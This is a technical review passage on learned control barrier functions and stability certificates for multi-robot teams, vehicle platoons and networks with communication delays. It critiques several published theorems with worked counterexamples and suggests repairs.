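The graph version of the method first appeared in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), whose safety theorem applies to a given number of robots. Under the GCBF+ theorem, which applies to any number, a team never has a collision if it starts in a joint state where all the values of h are zero or positive. The theorem assumes that no robots collide in any such state and that the robots' actions satisfy the barrier condition for every robot.

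This theorem cannot by itself extend a proof from eight robots to a thousand, because its assumptions must hold for a thousand. But those assumptions are local, since the rate of change of h depends on the robots in view and on their actions, which depend on the robots in their own view. Checking every possible arrangement within two sensing radii would therefore be enough.

That check would be enormous. In the experiments the sensing radius is 0.5 and the minimum spacing is 0.1, so a robot in the plane can have 84 others in view without any of them touching. With four state variables per robot, h then depends on 340 numbers, and its rate of change depends on even more. The largest single Lyapunov certificate that α,β-CROWN verified in the earlier table depended on only eight. Zhang, So and colleagues call it "difficult, if not impossible" to verify that their networks always keep the system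 safe. Nobody has shown that the learned function satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

### How training labels a state as safe

A robot that isn't touching anything may still be moving too fast to stop in time. If training requires h to be positive at such a state, no valid barrier function exists, because a collision is certain to follow. The 2023 version imposed this requirement.

GCBF+ labels states by simulation. In each round, the program starts from a sampled state and runs the current controller for 32 steps, or about one second for most of the simulated robots. The state counts as safe if the robot avoids collisions throughout the run, and as unsafe if the robot is already in a collision at the start. All other states get no label, and training does not constrain the sign of h there.

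This test misses a collision that first happens at step 33. In one experiment, shortening the look-ahead to four steps lowered the safety rate. With 64 steps, every robot stayed safe and 98 percent reached their goals, but training converged more slowly.

The controller needs a training target too. Earlier methods trained it to stay close to a simple goal-seeking controller that ignores the other robots, so training had to trade safety against arrival. GCBF+ computes actions that satisfy the barrier condition for all robots while staying as close as possible to the goal-seeking ones, then trains the controller to imitate them. This calculation involves the whole team but is only needed during training, which takes about three hours on a desktop computer. Afterwards, each robot runs its own 1.5-megabyte copy of the controller using what it can sense.

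### From eight robots to a thousand

The number of robots is a poor guide to a test's difficulty because the size of the area also matters. The table gives the average number of other robots within the sensing radius at the start of a run, calculated from the published areas and random starting positions, ignoring edge effects.

| Setting | Robots | Side of the area | Others in view |
|---|---|---|---|
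| Training, plane | 8 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Training, space | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Crowding test, plane | 1,024 | 8 | 12.6 |
| Crowding test, space | 1,024 | 4 | 8.4 |
| Obstacle test, plane | 1,024 | 32 | 0.8 |
| Obstacle test, space | 1,024 | 12 | 0.3 |

In tests with up to 128 obstacles, more than 98 percent of the robots reached their goals without a collision. These robots had simple linear dynamics and were about as spread out as in training. The tests show that the controller works with many robots in a large area, but they provide little evidence of how it performs when robots are crowded together.

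In the harder crowding tests, Zhang, So and colleagues report a safety rate above 80 percent with more than 1,000 robots. One system, a simplified car, was tested in a larger area, with about three others in view. The safety rate is the share of robots that never collide during the 4,096 steps of a run, so up to 200 of 1,024 robots may have collided at least once. Qin and colleagues average over time instead, so their 99.56 percent is not comparable.

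On robots with nonlinear dynamics, the success rate was above 55 percent, compared with less than 10 percent for the 2023 version. A reinforcement-learning method brought nearly all the robots to their goals but had many more collisions. A hand-written barrier function, with maximum braking when no safe action could be found, kept almost every robot safe, but few reached their goals. This method works only for robots whose acceleration the controller sets directly.

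With GCBF+, too, fewer robots arrive as the crowd gets denser. The goal-seeking controller can't resolve deadlocks, in which robots block one another and none moves aside. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which uses GCBF+ to steer its robots, leaves obstacles out of its scaling tests for this reason.

Zhang, So and colleagues also flew the controller on small Crazyflie drones. In 32 trials, six drones swapped places across a circle without a collision, and eight trials with added obstacles also succeeded. In other flights, eight drones swapped places, and four landed on moving ground robots. A laptop computed all the actions 50 times a second and simulated the laser readings, because the drones carry no laser. The 32 collision-free trials are encouraging, but at 95 percent confidence they rule out only collision rates above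 9 percent per trial.

### Certifying arrival and avoidance together

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues set out to prove that every robot reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. They call this proof a cooperative reach-while-avoid certificate. Each robot has a Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which depends on its own state, and a barrier function hᵢ, which depends on its own state and its neighbours' states.

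A neighbour mask records who currently counts. The number Aᵢⱼ is 1 if robot j is robot i itself or one of its nearest neighbours within the communication radius, up to a fixed maximum, and 0 otherwise. The two conditions are

dVᵢ/dt ≤ Σⱼ AᵢⱼλᵢⱼVⱼ

dhᵢ/dt ≥ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼμᵢⱼhⱼ.

The λᵢⱼ form a matrix Λ that must be Metzler and Hurwitz, as in the matrix-form rule for composing certificates. The matrix of the μᵢⱼ only has to be Metzler.

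When two robots move apart, the mask deletes a coupling from Λ, and the remaining matrix is still Hurwitz. The test for this is whether some list p of positive numbers makes every entry of Λp negative. Entry i is λᵢᵢpᵢ plus the terms λᵢⱼpⱼ of the other robots, none of which is negative. Deleting some of these terms cannot raise the entry, so the new matrix passes the test with the same p. For example, if Λ has rows (−2, 1) and (4, −3) and p = (1, 1.5), both entries of Λp are −0.5. Changing the 4 to 0 lowers the second entry to −4.5.

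It matters that the same p works for every neighbour list, because switching between stable modes at the wrong times can make a system unstable. With this p, the largest ratio Vᵢ/pᵢ falls in every mode, so no sequence of switches can make it grow.

If hᵢ reaches zero while all the other hⱼ are zero or positive, its own term in the barrier condition vanishes and its neighbours' terms are not negative, so hᵢ cannot become negative.

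Including neighbours' terms helps in proving arrival but not safety. In the Lyapunov condition, a neighbour far from its goal allows Vᵢ to rise for a while. In the barrier condition, a safe neighbour makes the requirement on robot i stricter. Suppose hᵢ = 0.2, hⱼ = 1, μᵢᵢ = −1 and μᵢⱼ = 0.5. Without the neighbour's term, hᵢ could fall at a rate of up to 0.2, but with it, hᵢ must rise at a rate of at least 0.3. As long as every robot is safe, any function that satisfies the barrier condition with the neighbours' terms also satisfies it without them.

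### The margin for time steps and model errors

The conditions refer to continuous time, but the verifier works with a learned model that advances in steps of length T. Zhou and colleagues close this gap with a margin. Let M be the highest speed at which the state can change. Within a time s, the state moves at most Ms, so its rate of change shifts by at most L_x Ms, where L_x is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Over a whole step this adds up to an error of ½L_x MT² in the state. Dividing by T and adding the drift in the slope of V gives

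½T(L_V L_x + L_V̇)M + L_V ε̂,

where L_V and L_V̇ are the Lipschitz constants of V and of its rate of change, and ε̂ is the largest error of the learned model. If all the constants are 1 and T is 0.05 seconds, as in the robot simulation, the time step contributes 0.05 to the margin.

The published margin is too small in two respects. The theorem uses the highest speed of one robot for M, but its proof requires the combined speed of the robot and its neighbours, which is twice as high with three equally fast neighbours. Also, ε̂ is the largest error on a grid and, unlike in their 2025 work on string stability, includes no allowance for the space between grid points. As in that work, the margin also makes the Lyapunov condition fail when all the robots are at their targets.

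The conditions on the sign of h are a more serious problem. They require h to be at least a fixed positive number at every state outside the unsafe set and negative at every state inside it. No continuous function can do this, because it would have to jump from negative to that positive number at the boundary. The verifier must therefore have proved something different from the published conditions.

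One could leave h unconstrained in a thin band around the unsafe set. This may be enough for the robots, whose controllers set their velocity directly. For vehicles, the band must widen with speed. A vehicle that is closing on another at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs a gap of 10 metres to match the other's speed, so h has to be negative at many states where no collision has happened yet. The simulated look-ahead in GCBF+ finds these states approximately.

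### Four robots at the edge of one another's view

Even with the mask, hᵢ can jump when a neighbour arrives. The inputs to hᵢ are the neighbours' states, with constants in the empty places, and the new neighbour's state replaces one of those constants. The proof nevertheless treats hᵢ as differentiable throughout. Each Vᵢ still changes continuously when the list of neighbours changes, because it depends only on the robot's own state.

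This matters in the published experiment, where a leader and three followers drive in a square formation with 2-metre diagonals and each robot senses its surroundings up to exactly 2 metres. When the formation is perfect, robots at opposite corners are at the limit of each other's sensing range, so the slightest error can add them to the list or remove them.

The cut-off suggested for GCBF+ would help, but if the list of neighbours has a fixed maximum length and is full, a robot that comes closer can displace one that is still well inside the radius. GCBF+ avoids this by making the list long enough to hold every robot that can fit within the radius without a collision. Alternatively, the verifier could check an extra inequality for each possible change to the list, to ensure that the change can't turn h from nonnegative to negative.

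In the simulation, the team passed three round obstacles on its way to a goal 20 metres ahead, with speeds limited to 1 metre per second. Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of encoding the neighbours and reported the following averages.

| Encoder | Mean speed (m/s) | Closest to an obstacle (m) | Closest to another robot (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.677 | 0.111 | 1.266 |
| Deep Sets, which ignores the order of neighbours | 0.682 | 0.087 | 1.265 |
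| Graph network | 0.687 | 0.272 | 1.267 |

Only the distance to obstacles differs much. Each robot's wheels are 0.2 metres from its centre, so if the distances were measured from the centres, only the graph network kept the wheels clear of the obstacles. Zhou and colleagues don't report a verification time for the robots.

### Three followers and three hundred

The second experiment is a platoon with a leader and three followers. The certificate raised the average time to collision, a common measure of traffic safety, from 27.4 to 27.9, while the speed error rose from 0.38 to 0.43. Separate certificates that ignore the other vehicles lowered the time to collision to 24.0. An average over the whole run is a poor measure of how close the vehicles came to colliding, which matters more for safety.

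Like the string-stability certificate, the Lyapunov condition can't hold when the whole platoon drives steadily above the target speed, and the leader's speed does vary in the simulations.

Training and verification together took 2,223 seconds for three followers and 7,207 seconds for six. The program timed out with 30 and 300 followers. The reported time for the reduced procedure is 2,223 seconds for 3, 30 and 300 followers because it reuses the certificate from the smallest platoon without computing anything new. The transfer theorem, which uses a one-to-one map, does not justify this reuse.

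A separate proof for each kind of neighbourhood could cover a column of 300 vehicles if each vehicle used only the states of a few others nearby. In this experiment, however, all the vehicles share their states with one another, so a vehicle in a column of 300 has a different neighbourhood from one in a column of three, unless its controller ignores most of the states it receives.

### Guarantees for larger teams

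Designers who want a learned barrier function must therefore choose between two methods. GCBF+ has steered more than a thousand simulated robots, but without a verified certificate. The other method's largest verified case is a platoon with six followers, and that verification relies on published conditions that still need correction. Some extensions of the graph approach do not change this choice. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds symmetries into the network, and *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) extends the learned functions to teams of different robots.

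In 2026, most progress towards proofs for changing teams came from methods that do not need to verify a neural barrier function. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), a fixed safety controller corrects each robot's actions, and the proof depends on the form of this controller. The proof covers any number of robots, provided that their dynamics are independent, that both robots in a pair apply the same collision constraint, and that each robot can satisfy its own constraints. The last assumption is strong in a crowd, where avoiding one robot may mean hitting another.

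Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, deal directly with units that join or leave the network. Their safety layer predicts the network's motion and solves an optimisation problem while the system runs. A unit may join even if this makes the network temporarily unsafe, as long as the layer can guarantee a return to safety. This guarantee is weaker than never leaving the safe set. It suits a platoon that must open a gap for a new vehicle better than drones about to collide. They tested the method in simulation and on a platoon of miniature race cars.

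*Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (2026) uses the certificate to determine when communication links change. While the robots are well inside the safe set, they don't communicate and rely on estimates of one another's states. A robot reconnects when its local certificate approaches the limit of the estimation error it can tolerate, and connected neighbours disconnect together once they are well clear of that limit again. The barrier function is a polynomial, so designers don't have to verify a neural network, but they do have to find a polynomial that works for the whole team.

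## Networks with communication delays

Even when robots and trucks stay connected, they act on old information about their neighbours, because measuring a state and sending it takes time. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues extended the row-sum certificates from their string-stability work to networks with these delays. Each unit knows its own current state but receives neighbours' states that are between one and τ steps old. The goal is still scalable ISS (sISS).

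### What old data does to the decrease condition

Suppose the gap errors in a column of trucks follow

eᵢ,ₖ₊₁ = 0.6eᵢ,ₖ + 0.3eᵢ₋₁,ₖ₋₁

and V is the size of the error. Without the delay, these trucks would satisfy the row-sum rule with ε = 0.1. Now let a truck and the one ahead of it both be at their targets, but let the truck ahead have been 1 metre off one step earlier. The present values are zero, so the row-sum inequality requires the next value to be zero as well. It is 0.3. The present state no longer determines what happens next, so a verifier has to consider the recent history.

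Each past state adds variables to the query. A two-state vehicle with one neighbour has four variables without delay. With a maximum delay of one step, the query includes the present and previous states of both vehicles, or eight variables. With a maximum delay of five steps, it includes each vehicle's state at six time steps, or 24 variables, and a disturbance can add two more. At ten grid points per axis, the grid grows from 10⁴ points to 10⁸ and then 10²⁴. A drone with six state variables that follows one other drone needs 24 variables for a delay of one step and 72 for five.

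### Razumikhin's condition

Two classical methods extend Lyapunov functions to delayed systems. A Krasovskii function takes the whole recent history as its input. *On Lyapunov theory for delay difference inclusions* (2010) proves that such a function exists exactly when the system is stable, but a neural network representing it would need the past states as extra inputs. A Razumikhin function depends only on the present state, and it has to decrease only when its recent values were not much larger than its present one.

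In continuous time, this condition is enough to keep V bounded. Let M be the highest value of V over the starting history, and suppose V later rises above M. At the first moment it does so, no recent value exceeds the present one, so the condition applies and V must be falling, which contradicts the rise. Myshkis, in *Razumikhin's Method in the Qualitative Theory of Processes with Delay*, describes the method as a continuous version of mathematical induction. Proving convergence as well requires the condition to apply even when recent values were slightly larger than the present one.

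Zhou and colleagues give each unit its own function Vᵢ and use a factor p > 1 for "slightly larger". Their condition on unit i is

if Vⱼ(xⱼ,ₖ₋ₛ) ≤ p · Vᵢ(xᵢ,ₖ) for the unit itself, for every neighbour j and for s = 1, …, τ,

then Vᵢ(xᵢ,ₖ₊₁) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ,ₖ) + ψ|dᵢ,ₖ|.

The weights in each row again add up to at most 1 − ε. In the truck example, the past value of 1 is larger than p times zero, so the condition requires nothing at that step. With p = 1.01, the value used in the experiments, the condition also requires nothing of a unit whose own value has just fallen by more than 1 percent.

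### A jump that the condition allows

The continuous-time argument relies on V passing through every level on its way up. In discrete time V can jump, and the published condition puts no limit on the next value when its "if" half fails. The following column shows the consequence. Let all states be zero or positive, let Vᵢ = xᵢ and τ = 1, and let

xᵢ,ₖ₊₁ = 0.5xᵢ,ₖ + 2 max(0, xᵢ₋₁,ₖ₋₁ − p · xᵢ,ₖ).

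Whenever the "if" half holds, the second term is zero and the unit's value halves, so the condition is met. But if the first unit starts at 1 and all the others at zero, the second unit reaches 2, the third 4 and the eleventh 1,024, so no single bound holds for columns of every length. If three such units form a ring, the pulse returns to the first unit after six steps at nearly eight times its original size, and the network is unstable. The theorem is therefore false as stated. When the "if" half fails, its proof bounds the unit's present value but does not bound its next value.

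Earlier discrete-time theorems did not have this gap. Mo, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Razumikhin-type ISS Lyapunov function and small gain theorem*, require that after every history

V(xₖ₊₁) ≤ κ · (largest V in the recent window) + a term for the disturbance,

with κ below 1. They report a similar requirement in the older work of Liu and Hill, in *Input-to-state stability for discrete time-delay systems via the Razumikhin technique*.

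The network theorem extends to delayed messages if the row-sum inequality uses each neighbour's value when it sent the message, instead of its present value, and holds after every history. If W is the largest value anywhere in the network over the last τ + 1 steps, every new value is at most (1 − ε)W + ψd. After τ + 1 steps, new values have replaced all those used to compute W. With ε = 0.1 and a maximum delay of τ = 5 steps, the effect of the initial errors shrinks by 10 percent every six steps instead of every step, while the bound on the effect of disturbances stays at 10ψd.

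This repair also removes most of the variables. The row-sum inequality lets a neighbour's state take any permitted value, so a proof without delays already covers old states, provided that neighbours influence one another only through messages. Gielen, Lazar and Teel prove the corresponding result for the max form in *Small-gain results for discrete-time networks of systems with delay*. They replace a link delayed by three steps with three extra units, each copying the one before it. The copies pass values on unchanged, so the small-gain condition still holds and a finite delay cannot make the network unstable.

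Trucks and inverters also influence one another physically, without delay. The gap between two trucks changes with the present speed of the truck ahead, even if the controller reacts to an older speed reading. The local inequality must then include both the present and the delayed state of the neighbour, and the gains of both count towards the row sum. For the two-state vehicle, this makes six variables, regardless of the maximum delay. However, the controller must tolerate delays of any length, so one that works only with fairly recent data would fail the test.

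Some stable systems fail every test of this kind. For example, a unit that subtracts half the error it measured one step ago follows xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 0.5xₖ₋₁, which is stable because every solution satisfies xₖ₊₄ = −0.25xₖ. If its last two errors were −1 and 1, the next is 1.5, and if they were 1 and −1, the next is −1.5. V would therefore have to be smaller at a distance of 1.5 than at 1, smaller still at 2.25, and so on, although it must grow with distance. Mo and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a window longer than the delay and considering only histories that the system can produce. For this unit, four steps are enough.

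Before this work, certificates for neural controllers with delays were rare. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems* (Schlaginhaufen, Wenk and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for training models of delayed systems to be stable, but does not certify networks of controlled units. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) gives fast linear tests that certify a neural controller for any delay. These tests require a positive system, whose states never become negative if they start at or above zero. Platoons generally do not meet this requirement because gap errors can be positive or negative.

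### Outside and inside a level set

A check of all conceivable histories would mostly cover ones that never occur, such as a truck's gap going from 10 metres to 20 and back within two tenths of a second. Zhou and colleagues therefore choose a level R and divide the verification into two stages.

Outside the level set, where at least one Vᵢ exceeds R, the program checks the if-then condition only on histories the network can reach from a chosen set of starting histories. It follows these histories for T_R steps, by which time every value should have dropped to R or below. Inside the level set, where all values are at most R, it checks the row-sum inequality at every state, without the "if" part. With R at least ψd/ε, this inequality is meant to keep the network inside the level set permanently.

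The first stage loses some of its benefit because it records the range of each variable at each past step separately. If one group of trajectories moves from 10 to 11 and another from 20 to 19, the recorded ranges also allow a move from 10 to 19.

The second stage has a more serious gap because it uses only present states. For example, suppose R = 0.15 and units follow xᵢ,ₖ₊₁ = 0.5xᵢ,ₖ + 0.4xᵢ₋₁,ₖ₋₁. If a unit and the one ahead are both at 0.15, and the one ahead was at 0.3 a step earlier, the network is inside the level set, but the unit's next value is 0.075 + 0.12 = 0.195, which is outside. To close the gap, the first stage should continue until all values have been at or below R for τ + 1 steps, and the second should include the neighbour's delayed state as a variable.

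The second stage also has the same two faults as the 2025 string-stability certificate. The margin makes the inequality fail at the targets, and a platoon that drives steadily above the target speed violates the inequality even without the margin.

### What the timings measure

An ablation removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Zhou and colleagues ran the full method, a version with only the reachable histories, a version with only certificate reuse among matching units, and a version with neither. The table gives verification times in seconds, averaged over three runs, for maximum delays of one and five steps. The time limit was five hours.

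| Network | Units | Full method, delay 1 / 5 | Reachable histories only, delay 1 / 5 | Reuse only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 385 / 372 | 4,753 / 4,635 | over 5 h | over 5 h |
| Platoon | 50 | 377 / 380 | over 5 h | over 5 h | over 5 h |
| Drones | 10 | 1,114 / 1,243 | 11,295 / 10,868 | over 5 h | over 5 h |
| Drones | 50 | 1,044 / 1,106 | over 5 h | over 5 h | over 5 h |
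| Microgrid | 6 | 1,998 / 1,970 | 8,931 / 8,853 | over 5 h | over 5 h |
| Microgrid | 50 | 1,999 / 1,961 | over 5 h | over 5 h | over 5 h |

Both parts are needed to finish the large networks. With reuse, 50 units take about as long as the small networks, as in the string-stability tests.

Reuse does not explain why runs with a delay of five steps take no longer than runs with a delay of one. For the vehicle, the full history grows from eight variables to 24. Even with two grid points per axis, this would multiply the number of points by 65,536, but the time fell from 385 to 372 seconds. The runs therefore cannot have covered the grid that the theorem describes, unless nearly all the variables had ranges so narrow that one point each was enough. The published algorithm lists simulated trajectories as a possible source of its initial data sets, and checking only those trajectories would take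 about the same time for either delay.

The verifier can validly leave out every past state except the one that enters the dynamics. The others matter only through the "if" half of the condition, and setting them to their targets can only make that half easier to satisfy. This again leaves six variables, so a grid with 20 points per axis would have 64 million points for any maximum delay. Zhou and colleagues do not describe such a reduction.

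### The grid in the appendix

According to the appendix, the grid spacing was 0.05 outside the level set and 0.01 inside it, with R = 0.15. At a spacing of 0.05, a state can be up to 0.071 from the nearest grid point in eight variables and up to 0.122 in 24. The theorem's margin is at least this distance times L_V(L_f + row sum), where L_V and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of V and the dynamics. For the platoon, L_f is at least 1 because the gap carries over from one step to the next.

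Suppose L_V is also 1 and the row sum is 0.95. The margin is then 0.138 for a delay of one step and 0.239 for five. If the values of a unit and its neighbour have all stayed at 0.16, just outside the level set, the "if" half holds, so the unit's next value must be at most 0.95 × 0.16 minus the margin. For a delay of one step, the value would have to drop from 0.16 to 0.014 at once. For five steps, it would have to become negative, which is impossible. The grid is too coarse if such a history must be checked. A flatter V would need a smaller margin, but the paper does not report the Lipschitz constants, the margins or the number of points the program checked.

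The time allowed for reaching the level set also conflicts with the paper's formula. The experiments assume that values shrink by a factor of 0.95 per step and follow the network for 50 steps. With p = 1.01, the smallest factor the formula allows is 0.995 for a delay of one step and 0.998 for a delay of five. Achieving the reduction assumed over those 50 steps would then take 516 steps for the shorter delay and 1,547 for the longer. Under the repaired theorem, with ε = 0.05, it would take 100 and 300 steps, respectively.

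The runs also set all disturbances to zero, so even a flawless check of this kind would not show how the network responds to disturbances, which is what an sISS certificate is mainly meant to establish.

### Are sampled reachable sets large enough?

The first stage is sound only if its sets contain every history the network can reach. Zhou and colleagues built these sets by simulating the closed loop, but simulated trajectories alone may miss states that the network can reach. They cite several methods for obtaining guaranteed outer bounds from samples. One of these, from *Sampling-Based Approximation Algorithms for Reachability Analysis with Provable Guarantees* by Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, runs a reachability analysis on each sampled state rather than only simulating it.

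For example, suppose a vehicle's error after some steps is the average of 20 independent starting errors, each drawn evenly between −1 and 1. The true range is −1 to 1, but the largest value in 30,000 random runs is typically only about 0.5, because nearly all 20 errors are very unlikely to be large and have the same sign. A verifier that uses the observed range would miss about half of the true range.

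Padding the sampled set helps if the padding is wide enough. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) pads the convex hull of the samples and proves that the estimate converges to the padded hull of the true set as the number of samples grows. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed by any method that uses only the end points of independent random trajectories. For the accuracies the theorem covers, the bound is at least 4ⁿ ln(1/(2δ)) samples in n dimensions, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Ten two-state vehicles have 20 dimensions, so for a 5 percent chance of failure the bound is about 2.5 trillion samples.

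This is a worst case over a class of systems, and the two-stage check needs only the range of each variable, which may take fewer samples to estimate than the full shape. Stable networks can also need fewer samples. In an extension, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, show that the number required falls as the time horizon grows if trajectories move closer together, though it remains exponential in the dimension. They also warn that a missed region with very little probability can lie far from the estimated set, so a high coverage rate does not rule out a large error.

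### Reuse with unequal delays

The reuse theorems require matching links to have identical delays. If every link in a ring has a different delay, no two units are equivalent in the sense of the symmetry theorem. Using a separate map for each neighbourhood is more flexible because it compares only a unit's own links. In a platoon where each vehicle receives data only from the one ahead, there are at most four kinds of pair, which gives at most 20 combinations of pair and delay if delays range from one to five steps. Twenty local checks, plus one for the front vehicle, could cover a column of any length. The number of delay combinations grows with the number of neighbours, and is already 25 for a unit with two.

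These theorems also assume that each link's delay is fixed, but real radio delays vary from message to message. Zhou and colleagues leave varying delays with a changing upper limit to future work. The repaired row-sum rule does not require matching or fixed delays, because it holds for every old state within the window.

Checking only reachable histories makes it harder to reuse a small network's certificate for a larger network. The transfer theorem assumes that the certificate holds for all histories, but the first stage checks only those that the small network can reach. The last vehicle in a column of 50 may encounter histories that never occur in a column of ten, so reusing the certificate would require showing that these histories lie within the ranges already checked.

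### Tracking errors

Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations with delayed data. The table gives the root-mean-square error between the units and their targets for a smaller and a larger disturbance. Predictor feedback uses a model to estimate the current state from delayed data. In the table, "Compositional ISS" is NeurISS, and "sISS" is the string-stability certificate that ignores delays.

| Controller | Platoon, 4 / 7 m/s | Drones, 0.5 / 3 m/s | Microgrid, 0.5 / 1 rad/s |
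|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.05 / 2.23 | 34.584 / 34.712 | 0.082 / 0.137 |
| Predictor feedback | 1.04 / 2.12 | 34.211 / 34.317 | 0.082 / 0.138 |
| Compositional ISS | 0.86 / 1.81 | 34.574 / 34.704 | 0.079 / 0.142 |
| sISS | 0.95 / 1.97 | 34.583 / 34.710 | 0.119 / 0.171 |
| Delay-aware method | 0.81 / 1.78 | 34.568 / 34.698 | 0.072 / 0.133 |

The new controllers have the smallest errors in the platoon and the microgrid. They reduce the original controllers' error by 20 to 23 percent in the platoon and by 3 to 12 percent in the microgrid. Much of the platoon's improvement does not depend on accounting for delays, because NeurISS, which ignores them, has an error within 6 percent of theirs under the smaller disturbance and 2 percent under the larger. In the microgrid, however, NeurISS makes the original controller clearly worse.

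For the drones, the improvement over the original controller is less than 0.05 percent. Predictor feedback reduces the error by about 1.1 percent, but it needs a model of the drones. Raising the disturbance sixfold changes every drone error by less than half a percent, so most of the measured error must have another cause.

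## A graph neural network as the certificate for a whole network

The platoon certificates measured each vehicle's distance from a fixed target speed, so they failed when the whole column drove steadily above that speed. Incremental stability instead requires two trajectories of the same system to approach each other, so it needs no fixed target. In *Scalable Formal Verification of Incremental Stability in Large-Scale Systems*, Basu, Anand and Jagtap (2025) set out to verify this property for networks of up to 1,000 units, using a graph neural network as the certificate.

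### Two copies of one system

Let x and x̂ be the states of two copies of a system that start differently and receive the outside inputs w and ŵ. The system is incrementally input-to-state stable if

|xₖ − x̂ₖ| ≤ β(|x₀ − x̂₀|, k) + γ(largest |w − ŵ| so far),

where β and γ play the same roles as in ordinary ISS. With equal inputs, the two copies forget where they started.

Stability at one point does not guarantee this. The single truck with de/dt = −e + e³ returns to its target from any gap error below 10 metres. If two such trucks face the same steady disturbance, which widens each gap by 3 metres per second, the truck that starts 7 metres off settles about 3.4 metres off, but the one that starts 8.5 metres off drifts away and never returns to its target.

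Conversely, trajectories can converge to one another without staying bounded. If xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + k, the difference between any two trajectories halves at each step, yet every trajectory grows without bound. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) must also assume that some trajectory converges before it can conclude that all of them converge to the same limit.

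Engineers want incremental stability when the inputs keep changing or the right trajectory is unknown in advance. An observer, for example, is a simulated copy of a plant that estimates states no sensor measures. It starts from a wrong guess and is useful only if the error dies out. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) also lists synchronization as a use. It describes the proof method as ordinary stability for a doubled system, whose target is the set of pairs with x = x̂. The Lyapunov function V(x, x̂) therefore has twice as many variables as usual.

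### Messages between neighbours

A graph neural network stores a list of numbers at each node of a graph. In one round of message passing, each node adds up its neighbours' lists, multiplies the sum by one trained matrix and its own list by another, adds the results and replaces negative numbers with zero. A second round would bring in information from two links away. Basu and colleagues use one round, followed by two ordinary layers of 20 neurons at each node. All nodes share the same weights.

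The output at node i is the function Vᵢ. Let zᵢ be the list of states of unit i and its neighbours, and ẑᵢ the same list in the other copy. The conditions are

a|zᵢ − ẑᵢ|^κ ≤ Vᵢ(zᵢ, ẑᵢ) ≤ b|zᵢ − ẑᵢ|^κ

Vᵢ(next zᵢ, next ẑᵢ) − Vᵢ(zᵢ, ẑᵢ) ≤ −c|zᵢ − ẑᵢ|^κ + σ|wᵢ − ŵᵢ|^κ,

where wᵢ now lists the outside inputs to these units. The composition rule is simple addition. If every Vᵢ falls when the inputs are equal, so does V₁ + … + V_N, and Basu and colleagues need no small-gain condition.

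However, a sum gives weak bounds for single units. It allows the combined difference of 1,000 units to be concentrated in one unit, so the bound for each unit gets worse as the network grows. The certificate would prove incremental stability at each size, but its bounds would depend on the size.

### Why the functions cannot fall one by one

The first test network is a ring of rooms with temperatures

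Tᵢ,ₖ₊₁ = Tᵢ,ₖ + φ(Tᵢ₊₁,ₖ + Tᵢ₋₁,ₖ − 2Tᵢ,ₖ) + θ(Tₑ − Tᵢ,ₖ),

where Tₑ is the outside temperature and φ and θ say how fast heat flows between rooms and to the outside. Suppose the two copies agree on rooms 1, 2 and 3, but room 4 is one degree warmer in the second copy. V₂ depends only on rooms 1 to 3, so it is zero. One step later, room 3 is φ degrees warmer in the second copy, and the lower bound makes V₂ positive. The decrease condition forbids this, so no function can satisfy the conditions, neural or otherwise.

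The published condition treats the neighbours' next states as if they depended only on the neighbourhood, but the neighbours have other neighbours. The repair is to let each inequality include the influence of other units and to limit that influence, which brings back a small-gain condition. For the rooms, let eᵢ be the temperature difference between the copies in room i. If 2φ + θ is at most 1, then

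|eᵢ,ₖ₊₁| ≤ (1 − 2φ − θ)|eᵢ,ₖ| + φ|eᵢ₋₁,ₖ| + φ|eᵢ₊₁,ₖ|.

Each room keeps 1 − 2φ − θ of its difference and passes φ to each neighbour, so each step reduces the sum of all the differences to at most 1 − θ times its previous value. The weights in each row also add up to 1 − θ, so the same bound holds for the largest difference, however many rooms there are.

The single round of message passing causes another problem in the room example. If the left neighbour is one degree warmer in the second copy and the right neighbour one degree cooler, their sum is unchanged. The graph neural network then outputs Vᵢ = 0, as it would for two identical copies, although the lower bound requires Vᵢ to be positive. Requiring Vᵢ ≥ a|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|^κ for the unit's own state would be enough, since the sum over all units covers every unit's state. The second test network avoids the problem because each unit takes input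 from only one neighbour.

### From samples to the whole region

Training draws random pairs of states and inputs and penalises violations of the three inequalities, including a margin. To extend the result to the whole region, Basu and colleagues use the grid-and-Lipschitz argument for pairs of states. They choose sample points so that every neighbourhood state and every input lies within ε of one. Their theorem covers networks of identical units. If the inequalities hold with a margin m for all pairs of distinct sample points, and

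m ≥ √2Lε,

then they hold everywhere, where L is the largest Lipschitz constant of the three inequalities. The factor √2 appears because each copy can be ε away from its sample. The decrease condition also contains two inputs, so when these vary too, the factor should be 2.

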